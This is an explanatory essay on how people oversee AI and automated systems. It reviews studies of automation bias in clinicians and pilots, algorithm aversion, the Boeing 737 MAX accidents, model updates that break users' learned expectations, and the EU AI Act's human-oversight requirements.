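One might expect training to protect people from following wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate their output critically.

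Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as ordinary references. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

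Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 percent and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnoses were accurate in 90.5 percent and 76.1 percent of cases, respectively. These averages include three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points, twice the average difference.

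The trial does not show whether the course helped. Every participant had taken it, so nobody knows whether untrained physicians would have lost more points or fewer. No group worked without AI either, so the trial does not show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4o, but the researchers planted the errors, so the trial tested how physicians respond to wrong advice, not how often they will receive it.

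*From model failure to system harm* reports consistent results from a larger randomised study of 457 other clinicians. Systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians from this effect.

People may also find it hard to tell afterwards whether AI has helped them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) reports on 185 medical students who had not yet begun clinical placements. Their accuracy improved overall with AI, most of all among those who had been weakest without it. However, while 65 students improved, 26 got worse. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they could apparently notice that it had changed their minds without being able to tell whether it had helped.

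### Pilots who knew what the software left out

In the experiments with physicians and radiologists, participants had to discover for themselves that some advice was wrong. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) had 32 airline pilots, in four groups of eight, fly three emergencies in a simulator with software for choosing an alternative airport. The researchers told the pilots about the relevant limit in advance, explaining that the software considered only the information in its table of airports.

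In the last scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. Hanover was the obvious alternative, but every other flight bound for Hamburg would also head there, and the table had no column for traffic. Researchers counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering the extra traffic.

| Version of the software | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
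|---|---|
| Table of airports only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations when the emergency occurred | 6 of 8 |
| Coloured warnings throughout the flight | 4 of 8 |
| Both warnings and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the result for recommendations alone differed significantly from the plain table. Each group had eight pilots, so the size of the sixfold difference is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 39. Pilots who asked about the company's preferences were also told that Hanover was acceptable, which may have made the recommendation more persuasive.

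The software added up weighted scores that the researchers had set by hand and did not use machine learning, but pilots could hardly have worked out why it ranked one airport above another. The study is still the most informative here about oversight, because the pilots had a correct statement of the error boundary and most of the group that received recommendations did not use it. Sarter and Woods had found the same kind of inert knowledge in pilots training for the 737.

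The two pilots in that group who did think of traffic had both set the recommendations aside and come up with their own options first. Two people are too few to establish a rule, but it is plausible that starting from "Where should I go?" leads a pilot to think of what other aircraft are doing, whereas a pilot who starts from "Is there anything wrong with Hanover?" looks along the row for Hanover and finds nothing.

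Even a warning that pilots considered unimportant could influence them. The software highlighted slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Pilots who didn't see the highlighting hardly mentioned the runways. One pilot who saw it said the condition was fine but that red "doesn't look so good", so he had looked a bit at Hanover.

An earlier scenario, in which a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, shows why such studies need a group without AI. The software favoured Casablanca, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose it. Seven of the eight pilots who had a plain table without AI chose Casablanca too, because it was closest, so agreement with the software is not enough to show that pilots were obeying it.

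In the final interviews, seventeen pilots asked what the software's figures included, such as whether the fuel remaining on arrival at an airport included the final reserve. Knowing this would help a pilot recognize when a figure needs correcting. Pilots rarely asked how the software worked. Three wanted to know why it had recommended a particular airport, and four asked how it weighted the criteria.

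The difficulty of a decision also matters. Zhang and Reicherts (2025) review their own experiments in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* and report that people often relied on AI appropriately in easy decisions but too much in hard ones. Someone with no idea of the right answer has nothing to compare the recommendation with. Following it may then be sensible, but doing so gives no protection against the system's errors.

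### Checking in the wrong place

A person with a wrong theory may check carefully and still miss the error. Suppose a nurse believes that a sepsis model is wrong only when it receives bad data. This belief is natural for someone used to monitors, which sound false alarms when a sensor slips off a finger. It resembles the A320 trainees' view that correct button-pushing prevents surprises. When a patient who looks ill gets a low score, the nurse replaces the oxygen sensor, measures the blood pressure again and confirms that the laboratory results belong to the right patient. She finds nothing wrong with the data, so she accepts the score.

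But the patient has recently had an organ transplant, and the developers' data included very few such patients. Drugs that suppress the immune system can hide the usual signs of infection, so accurate readings produce a misleading score. The nurse could not have found this problem with her checks, and they have made her more confident in the wrong answer.

If 10 of a ward's 100 wrong scores came from faulty readings and 90 from unfamiliar kinds of patient, a nurse who checked every reading perfectly would catch only 10. She could catch many more by asking whether the developers had tested the model on patients like the one she was treating, and calling a physician when they had not.

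The fixed-threshold theory and the idea that a sepsis model hallucinates like a chatbot can misdirect checking in the same way. In each case, the person checks before acting, as a hospital would want. Judged by a log of how often staff check, they would all look like careful overseers.

No experiment appears to have tested this directly by giving clinicians different theories of failure and recording what they checked. The argument follows from what the checks can detect. The behavior of the mammogram readers, who looked carefully at the marks and too little elsewhere, supports it indirectly to some extent.

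### Beliefs measured and beliefs inferred

A person may follow wrong advice without holding a wrong theory. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) describes an experiment, mostly with nurses, that measured trust in recommendations separately from the decision to accept them. On average, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. They might have found the advice plausible, wanted to save effort or had no way to check it. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mainly on their own judgment when assessing images.

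The experiments differ in how much they reveal about what participants believed.

| Participants | Direct evidence about beliefs | What researchers inferred from behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers playing the Marvin game | None beyond their choices | Where they thought Marvin failed |
| 27 radiologists | Ratings of the system's accuracy and of their own confidence | Automation bias |
| 10 mammogram readers | None, although cameras recorded their eye movements | Reduced attention to unmarked cancers |
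| 44 AI-trained physicians | None among the main outcomes | Automation bias |
| 32 pilots | Spoken reasoning and interviews | Over-reliance |
| Mostly nurses, judging written cases | Ratings of trust | Reliance |
| 185 medical students | Ratings of the AI's influence | Automation bias |
| 48 people writing cover letters | A quiz about the writing assistant | Quality of oversight |

A radiologist's estimate of a system's overall accuracy does not show which of its mammogram readings she would doubt. The pilots' spoken reasoning comes closest to showing doubts about particular cases, because it reveals whether they thought of traffic. Researchers could test this more directly by asking professionals to predict, case by case, whether the system would be right, and then recording whether they followed it. This would separate people who did not expect an error from those who suspected one and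 followed the system anyway. The first group needs better information about the system, while the second may need more time or authority.

### Knowing how the assistant works

The cover-letter experiment used a quiz to measure understanding. Rismani and colleagues distinguish a functional mental model, which covers how to use a system, from a structural one, which also covers how it works. The structural group learned that a language model generates the suggestions, that the platform filters them before showing them, and that the text already in the letter affects the next suggestions.

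The structural group accepted more flawed suggestions and left more errors in its letters, although the researchers had expected it to catch more errors. The difference in errors left in the letters was moderate (0.67 standard deviations). Yet the two groups requested, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates, and raters found no difference in the relevance, flow or tone of the letters.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that the fuller explanation made the assistant seem more competent. Another possible reason is that knowing how a language model works could not help anyone predict where the mistakes would be, because the researchers had planted them in two of every five suggestions, chosen at random. Someone who had learned that the platform filters its suggestions might even have assumed that it had removed the bad ones.

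The comparison on accepted errors was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for the number of tests they ran. Native English speakers made up 67 percent of the functional group and 42 percent of the structural group. A further analysis found no sign that native language explained the difference in accepted errors, but with 48 people it could easily have missed an effect.

Rismani and colleagues, by contrast, cite evidence that drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control override unsafe behaviour better than those who know only the controls. The two findings are compatible. A driver who knows that cruise control follows the car ahead can predict that it will speed up when that car leaves the lane. Knowing how the system works therefore helps predict some of its errors, whereas knowing how the writing assistant worked gave no information about the planted mistakes.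 A hospital model probably falls between the two. A nurse who knows that it works from the health record has reason to doubt it when the record is incomplete, but knowing that it has many layers does not help her predict which patients it misjudges.

An experiment with cover letters cannot show how large the effect would be in a cockpit or on a hospital ward. The participants were mostly in their twenties, had about 20 minutes and were applying to a fictional company, so they may reasonably have cared more about finishing than about punctuation. Physicians have more reason to check a risk score, but they cannot tell that it is wrong just by reading it, as the participants could with a spelling mistake.

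### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions
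- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act's oversight duties fall on developers and employers, who must put a nurse, for example, in a position to catch errors. It does not require the nurse herself to catch them. A separate article covers AI literacy.

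When the EU passed the Act in 2024, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as emergency patient triage and safety components in electricity supply. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date was 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, but the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it makes aviation rules.

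The phrase "capacities and limitations" is well chosen because it describes a system's error boundary better than it describes the mechanism. The Act also requires instructions to state, where appropriate, how a system performs for particular groups of people. A nurse could use this information to decide which scores to check.

People who can override a system may still not recognise when they should. *From model failure to system harm* cites recent work arguing that a clinician's presence is not enough without knowledge, mental space, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. The pilots diverting from Hamburg had most of these and were under no time pressure, but most of those who received only recommendations overlooked the traffic.

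## How experience, accidents and software updates change a theory

Using a system does not reliably correct a person's theory of it. The pilots bound for Hamburg were new to their software, and someone who used it for years might learn to think of traffic. But airline pilots' attitudes to automation were much the same in 1998 as a decade earlier, and researchers have found radiologists whose knowledge of a system did not improve with use. To learn from experience, people have to find out when the system was wrong and connect the error with the right cause.

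### Learning without outcomes

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much trust in an AI assistant depends on finding out whether its answers were right. Participants answered reasoning questions with two possible answers, then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the group, the model argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations.

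When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they sided 67 percent of the time with a model that had always been right and 21 percent of the time with one that had always been wrong. Without the answers, they could not tell the two models apart, siding 38 percent of the time with the one that had always been right and 48 percent of the time with the one that had always been wrong.

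The questions were so hard that an earlier group of 90 students got only 47 percent right, about the same as guessing, so participants could easily find a wrong argument as convincing as a right one. Clinicians are in a similar position when they consult software about a case they find difficult. Participants relied on the model heavily from the start, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of errors. Users who never see such evidence may keep their initial level of trust.

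In hospitals, the evidence is often late or missing. Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* dismissed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment, alerts about patients already being evaluated for sepsis, and alerts about patients not in their care. Many of these alerts may have been correct. A clinician who remembers them as useless could conclude that the system is inaccurate, when its real fault is repeating what staff already know. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians said that sepsis alerts were rarely accurate or informative.

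Neither set of interviews established how often anyone checks what happened after a dismissal. Suppose a physician dismisses 40 alerts in a year and four of those patients turn out to have sepsis. If another team makes the diagnosis a day later, she may keep believing all 40 dismissals were right.

### Why one error can outweigh several successes

Even prompt feedback often doesn't change people's stated beliefs. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3 percent of trials.

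Some of these people may have changed their minds slightly without moving the slider. But participants who never changed a rating finished an average of about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21 for the others, even though feedback had contradicted their expectations just as much.

An unchanged belief can also be reasonable if it rests on a lot of evidence. Biswas and colleagues compared participants with an ideal learner. If the learner initially expects the AI to be right with probability *p*, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from *S* earlier cases, then after *c* successes and *f* failures the new estimate should be

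(*Sp* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*).

If someone expects 80 percent accuracy based on 10 cases, one success raises the estimate to 9/11, or about 82 percent, while one failure lowers it to 8/11, or about 73 percent. The failure changes the estimate four times as much because it was less expected. If the estimate were based on 1,000 cases, one failure would lower it only from 80 to 79.9 percent.

People who give more weight to an error than to a success are therefore not necessarily irrational. They would show a bias if they reacted more strongly to a machine's error than to the same error by a person.

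### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes five studies that looked for this bias. In the first, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done. Before choosing whether their own predictions or a statistical model's would determine their bonus, some saw 15 of the model's predictions with the true results, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither.

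The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in forecasts about business students, and 90 to 97 percent larger in two studies about airline passenger numbers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though 83 percent of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing human forecasts go wrong did not consistently reduce confidence in the human.

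Seeing the model perform sometimes had a modest effect on whether people chose it. In the largest study, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to get an answer exactly right. Of these, 63 percent chose the model if they had not seen it perform, and 55 percent chose it if they had.

Later work suggests that the kind of mistake matters. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman's *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* reports four experiments on mistakes that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. These put participants off more than equally large mistakes that were harder to spot. Participants reacted similarly when another person made a blatant mistake, so some of the apparent prejudice against algorithms may be a general reaction to such mistakes. In one experiment, giving participants more expertise weakened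 the reaction, so it might be weaker among experienced clinicians, although they would also recognise more mistakes as blatant.

People do not always judge machines more harshly than humans. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed language models 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent, and a good record helped the models more than it helped the humans. The 2015 studies used a statistical formula that produced numbers without supporting arguments, whereas a chatbot can produce arguments for a wrong answer.

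Evidence is mixed on how errors affect clinicians' trust in these systems. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found cases in which trust collapsed after errors even though the system was performing within its expected range, and others in which reliance did not change. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 59 nurses and nine physicians judged 21 recommendations, 11 of them wrong, and learned after each one whether it was correct. Their trust fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale over the series, and the decline appeared in just one of the two sets of cases. They might have reacted more strongly if, like the forecasters, they had made a single choice between the software and an alternative for all later cases.

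Developers can reduce aversion to algorithms without improving anyone's theory of how they work. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. In *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), 1,167 participants made more use of algorithms labelled as "learning". In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion. The average effect was small (0.23 standard deviations), but changing the setting in which people use the algorithm had larger effects.

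None of these measures shows a nurse which outputs to doubt. A "learning" label on a locked medical system could also encourage the false belief that the software learns from her corrections.

### First impressions

If people update less over time, their first few cases could have a lasting influence. Biswas and colleagues found some evidence that updating declines, since ratings changed in about 37 percent of the first three trials of each task and in roughly 30 percent of later ones. In the mammogram experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists saw ten correct suggestions first and later followed wrong advice. No comparison group saw wrong suggestions first, so the early correct ones may not explain why the radiologists did this.

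*Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease?* did vary the order in which physicians received correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions, and found them equally inclined to accept later suggestions regardless of the order. The evidence that early successes lead clinicians to trust a system too readily is therefore weaker than the mammogram experiment alone suggests.

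### Surprises that leave trust unchanged

Airline pilots seldom lose much trust after an automation surprise. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) reports a survey of 200 pilots, recruited mainly in the Netherlands, 180 of whom described their most recent surprise. Fifty-nine percent said their trust in the system had not changed, and only 9 percent reported a marked drop. The typical respondent had 7,500 flying hours, and so could weigh one surprise against a long record of smooth operation.

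The pilots' explanations are more worrying. They could name several causes, and 63 percent included a system malfunction, while 19 percent included their own lack of knowledge. The researchers interpreted many of the reported malfunctions as misunderstandings because aircraft systems are so reliable, but they did not check individual cases. If they are right, many pilots noticed something unexpected but mistook it for a malfunction, and so had no reason to revise their theory of how the system normally works.

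### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two accidents forced pilots to revise their understanding of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it so that the MAX would handle like the previous 737. The case shows how pilots learn about hidden automation, but it is weak evidence about machine learning because MCAS was rule-based software.

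Boeing had not explained MCAS in the flight crew manual. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues focus on Lion Air flight 610 because its crew did not know that MCAS existed. The flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. A faulty sensor on the left side was giving a wrong value for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. From takeoff, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and other alerts showed that the left and right instruments disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, they unknowingly armed MCAS, which relied on the same sensor.

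The pilots could feel the nose going down, but their training misled them about how to stop it. If a faulty autopilot moves the stabiliser, pulling back on the control column cuts off the motor. Boeing's engineers had disabled that cut-off while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling back. The same action would stop one program but not the other, and the crew had no indication which program was responsible. Barshi and colleagues point out that this behaviour would have looked random to a pilot, although designers could predict it completely.

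The captain nevertheless kept the aircraft flying through 21 MCAS activations, each time using a thumb switch to bring the stabiliser back. He did not mention this to the first officer, and Barshi and colleagues suggest that he may not have been fully aware of it himself. When the captain handed over control, the first officer had not learned the method from sitting beside him. He did not use the switch enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

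The crew could also have kept MCAS inactive by leaving the flaps extended. The captain extended them again after the first activation, but the crew later retracted them and had no theory connecting the flaps to the stabiliser's movement.

Pilots had heard of MCAS by March 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed. That crew supposedly knew about it and had received a reminder of how to disable it. Knowing that a function exists evidently does not guarantee that a crew can deal with it close to the ground amid loud warnings, when fear makes it harder to work through a complicated problem.

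Regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide. Before allowing it to fly again in November 2020, the US Federal Aviation Administration required pilots to study MCAS and practise handling MCAS-related failures in a simulator. Boeing also changed the software so that MCAS compares readings from two sensors and no longer activates repeatedly in the same event. A pilot whose understanding of MCAS comes from news reports of the crashes therefore has a theory about a version that is no longer in service.

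### Passing the lesson on

A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash and had the same fault. They switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's written report listed some of the warnings but left out the shaking control column and the switches they had used, so the next crew could not learn from it how to handle the fault.

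Aviation has organised ways to prevent such losses. In the United States, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics, removes identifying details and publishes what others can learn from them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. In American medicine, device manufacturers must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their products, and clinicians can report them voluntarily.

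Both systems depend on someone noticing that the software was involved, which is easier in a cockpit than in a hospital. In the survey of automation surprises, 89 percent of pilots had noticed the surprise themselves. A sepsis model that wrongly gives a patient a low score produces no alert and no visible malfunction, so staff may record a late diagnosis without mentioning the software.

Reports also cover only part of what pilots experience. *Models of Automation Surprise* estimates that a pilot has about three surprises a year, but only one every three years is serious enough to be reportable. On that estimate, only the crew would learn from roughly eight in nine surprises, unless they told others.

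Lessons also apply more widely in aviation because airlines fly many copies of the same aircraft with much the same software. Neighbouring hospitals may run different versions of a model, or the same version on very different patients. A useful report about machine learning would have to state the version and describe the patient, so that readers could judge whether its lesson applied to them.

### An update that makes the team worse

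Suppose a nurse has correctly learned a system's weaknesses. In the earlier example of 800 common and 200 unusual cases, she was right in 80 percent of each kind and did best by following the system only in common cases. The developer then releases a version that is much better in unusual cases and slightly worse in common ones.

| Percentage of right answers | Before the update | After the update |
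|---|---|---|
| System in common cases | 95 | 92 |
| System in unusual cases | 60 | 99 |
| System alone, all cases | 88 | 93.4 |
| Nurse who follows it only in common cases | 92 | 89.6 |

The system has improved by 5.4 points, but the nurse's results have fallen by 2.4. She now follows it where it has become worse and overrides it where it has become better than she is. She would do best to always follow it, which would give 93.4 percent.

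If she only partly changes her habit, she may still be less accurate than before the update. If she follows the new version in a share *s* of unusual cases, she gets 896 + 38*s* of the 1,000 cases right. She got 920 right before the update, so *s* has to reach 24/38, or about 63 percent, for her to match that.

She could discover the improvement quickly if she looked for it. The old version had less than a 1 percent chance of getting ten unusual cases in a row right, while the new one has about a 90 percent chance. But she has stopped relying on the system in those cases, so she may not check whether it was right.

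The decline in accuracy on common cases is much harder to see. In 100 common cases, she should expect eight errors instead of five, but the old version would have made eight or more by chance about 13 percent of the time.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used the Marvin game to demonstrate the problem in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Workers judged 150 objects, and halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. When the new version made no new kinds of error, workers earned more. When it made errors on objects that workers had learned to trust it with, they earned less than they would have with no update, because they had to relearn the error boundary.

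The researchers measure the compatibility of an update with this score:

*C* = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right.

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. In the nurse's example, the old version got 880 cases right. The new version would still get 814 to 856 of those right, depending on which cases it gets wrong, for a score of 0.93 to 0.97. Her results fell despite this high score.

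Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger data set improved every model, but compatibility, the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new model also got right, ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40. At the lowest score, the new model was wrong in 60 percent of the cases that the old one had got right. These were simulated updates with an unusually large increase in data, so they don't show what a typical hospital update does.

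Developers can reduce the problem by penalizing the new model during training when it does badly on cases the old one got right. In the experiments, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but a heavy one reduced accuracy. Preserving every old success could therefore leave patients with a less accurate model.

In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) fitted the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off by about 20 percent on average and by up to 300 percent for some users. In a hospital, though, two nurses on the same ward could end up with different versions of the software, and one nurse's warning might not apply to the other's version.

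Telling users about an update should help if the notice is specific. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It also reports that even a brief notice that the model had changed helped repair trust after failures. A notice without details could therefore restore unwarranted trust in the new version. The nurse would benefit from knowing that the system now does better than she does in unusual cases but slightly worse than before in common ones.

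### Old anecdotes and new models

Consumer AI changes much faster than most approved medical or aviation software, which often stays fixed between reviewed releases. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) introduced a test of reasoning across many disciplines, and every model tested scored below 10 percent. Scores have since risen several-fold, partly because newer models can use tools. A physician who thinks chatbots are hopeless at hard questions because one did badly on them in early 2025 is therefore judging them by software that few people still use.

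Someone who watches chatbots improve every few months may make the opposite mistake and assume that the sepsis model at work has improved too, when the hospital has been running the same version for three years. The version number and the date of the last update are a better guide than general AI news to whether a colleague's story about a system still applies.

### Systems that adapt or differ between hospitals

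An adaptive system may have no clear update date to look up. Hatherley and Sparrow acknowledge that clinicians already cope with some such variation, since treatments change and hospitals set up the same equipment differently. But an adaptive system could change faster than clinicians can learn its new weaknesses.

Models that keep learning can suffer from "catastrophic forgetting", in which new data overwrite what the model learned earlier and its performance suddenly drops. A nurse's theory of such a system could be accurate after thorough testing in spring and dangerously wrong by summer.

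Hospitals could keep their copies of a model from diverging through federated learning, in which sites train a shared model without handing over patient records. What staff learn about the model at one hospital would then be more likely to hold at another. However, a shared model may suit a hospital's patients less well than one fitted to them, and some hospitals cannot afford the necessary computing equipment.

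When Hatherley and Sparrow wrote in 2022, the FDA was considering a scheme in which manufacturers would describe in advance how a system could change. The agency issued final guidance on such plans in December 2024. These plans limit what may change, but clinicians still need to be told when a system has changed.

Adaptive systems also make tinkering riskier. Hatherley and Sparrow expect some clinicians to steer the system by choosing what data they enter, much as people try to train their Spotify or Netflix recommendations. If a physician enters a false age into a locked model to see what happens, only the estimate on the screen changes. If an adaptive model learns from that entry, the experiment could affect its advice about later patients.

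## What training, tutorials and explanations correct

Experience corrects people's theories of a system slowly and unevenly, so hospitals and developers also teach users directly, through tutorials before first use, explanations beside each output, practice sessions and longer courses. These can change what people know about the system, how much they trust it, how often they follow it and how many decisions they get right, but improving one does not guarantee improving the others. A nurse might learn from a tutorial that a model misses sepsis in transplant patients, and still accept a low score for a transplant patient because the ward is busy.

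### Twenty Dutch radiologists

Ewals and colleagues measured all four in their trial of software that marks lung nodules on CT scans and estimates whether they are cancerous. The participants were 17 specialists and three trainees from seven Dutch hospitals.

The researchers compared two tutorials. Both used three example scans to show what the software did well and where it failed, including missed nodules and false alarms. The "informative" version only presented this material. The "reflective" version also asked four questions and told the radiologists whether their expectations were correct.

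The researchers paired each tutorial with each of two kinds of output, which made four groups of five radiologists. Half saw the marked nodules, a label of benign or malignant for each, and a confidence level. The other half also saw an explanation listing each nodule's diameter, solidity, margin and location. Everyone then assessed seven scans, first alone and then with the software's findings, and could change their answers.

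The radiologists took an 11-question quiz about what the software could do, answering "yes", "no" or "I do not know". They averaged 5.7 correct answers before the tutorial and 8.6 immediately after it. Guessing randomly between "yes" and "no" would average 5.5, so they started with little usable knowledge of this system. Their scores did not change significantly after they used the software on the seven scans.

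The reflective tutorial had no significant advantage over the informative one. Ewals and colleagues suggest that both tutorials were already clear, or that radiologists reflect without prompting. The trial was also too small to rule out a useful difference. With ten radiologists per tutorial and a standard deviation of about two points, a comparison of final scores has a margin of error of nearly two questions, which is more than half the total gain from onboarding.

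The radiologists knew more after the tutorials, but their trust in the software did not change significantly. Trust then fell only among those who saw explanations while assessing the scans. Some radiologists had noticed that nodules with similar descriptions could receive different probabilities of cancer. Ewals and colleagues think the fall in trust may have been appropriate, because the model might really be inconsistent.

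However, the explanations were descriptions of the nodules that two expert radiologists, not the model, had produced by hand, and the participants did not know this. The model may have distinguished two nodules by features that the descriptions left out. The participants had correctly noticed that the explanations did not account for the output, but they could not tell from this whether the output was wrong.

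Neither the tutorial nor the type of output significantly affected how often radiologists changed their answers. Across 140 assessments, they changed their nodule count in 27, the estimated probability of cancer in 32 and the recommended follow-up in 12. The follow-up recommendation, which matters most for the patient, was correct in 94 assessments before the radiologists saw the software's findings and in 100 afterwards. This small improvement came from using the software, so it does not show that the tutorials helped. They also became more confident in their recommendation in 22 assessments, although only seven recommendations went from wrong to right.

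The trial had no group without a tutorial, so some of the rise in quiz scores could have come from answering the same questions twice. Because all the scans came from patients with lung cancer, extra caution had little downside. In ordinary practice, a tutorial that made radiologists more cautious could also lead to unnecessary scans. Several authors worked for Philips, which sells medical imaging equipment, so an independent replication would be valuable.

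### Explanations beside the advice

Many clinicians expect explanations to increase their trust. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79 percent of the acute-care clinicians surveyed agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, but only 47 percent agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights. The Dutch trial shows why this expectation may be wrong in a particular case, because a clinician may find that the actual explanation makes little sense and then have good reason to trust the system less.

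The form of an explanation can also affect decisions. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises a 2026 study, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, of radiologists who used a large language model. The radiologists performed best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow incorrect suggestions when it gave a differential diagnosis, the list of possible conditions that doctors often write. This may be because a radiologist can spot a faulty step in an argument but has less to check in a list of plausible conditions.

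Other explanations seem to have no effect on reliance. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found two studies in which reliance did not change despite added explanations or better integration into clinicians' work. But clinicians' judgment can improve even if their average reliance stays the same. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, and clinicians accept 70 percent of each. If an explanation led them to accept 85 percent of the right ones and 55 percent of the wrong ones, their overall reliance would still be 70 percent, but they would make fewer errors.

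### Documents and practice rounds

Operators can also prepare by reading about a system or practising with it. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods in a computer game simulating military reconnaissance. A model card is a short document about a machine-learning model's purpose, performance and limits.

The 60 participants were students and academic staff, most of them regular video-game players. Each flew one aircraft while software flew another. The two had to identify targets and then fly dangerously close to the hostile ones to identify their weapons. The software's aircraft could withstand more damage, so giving it the dangerous work made sense.

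Twenty people read a six-page document, inspired by model cards, about how the software made decisions and what its strengths and weaknesses were. Another 20 flew a practice round with the software, and the remaining 20 learned only how to give it commands. All 60 then played four rounds.

The readers and the practice group both told the software to identify weapons more often than the untrained group did. The difference was largest in the first two rounds, after which the untrained group moved towards the same strategy. Preparation seems to have taught people sooner what they would have discovered anyway, at least in a game where they could see the damage immediately. It did not improve overall results. The readers averaged 1,287 points a round, the practice group 1,295 and the untrained group 1,275.

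The readers tended to leave all the danger to the software, which protected them from very low scores but kept many from the highest ones. Eight said they needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. People who had practised were more willing to let the software set its own priorities, but they reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues sensibly recommend combining a document with structured training and free experimentation, but they did not test the combination.

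Participants answered three quiz questions about what the software would do in different situations. The readers averaged 1.85 correct answers, the practice group 1.84 and the untrained group 1.50. These differences were not statistically significant. Each question was in effect a choice between two answers, so guessing would also average 1.50.

The results may not carry over to machine learning, because the software in the game followed written rules, which its designers could describe exactly.

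### Teaching where a system fails

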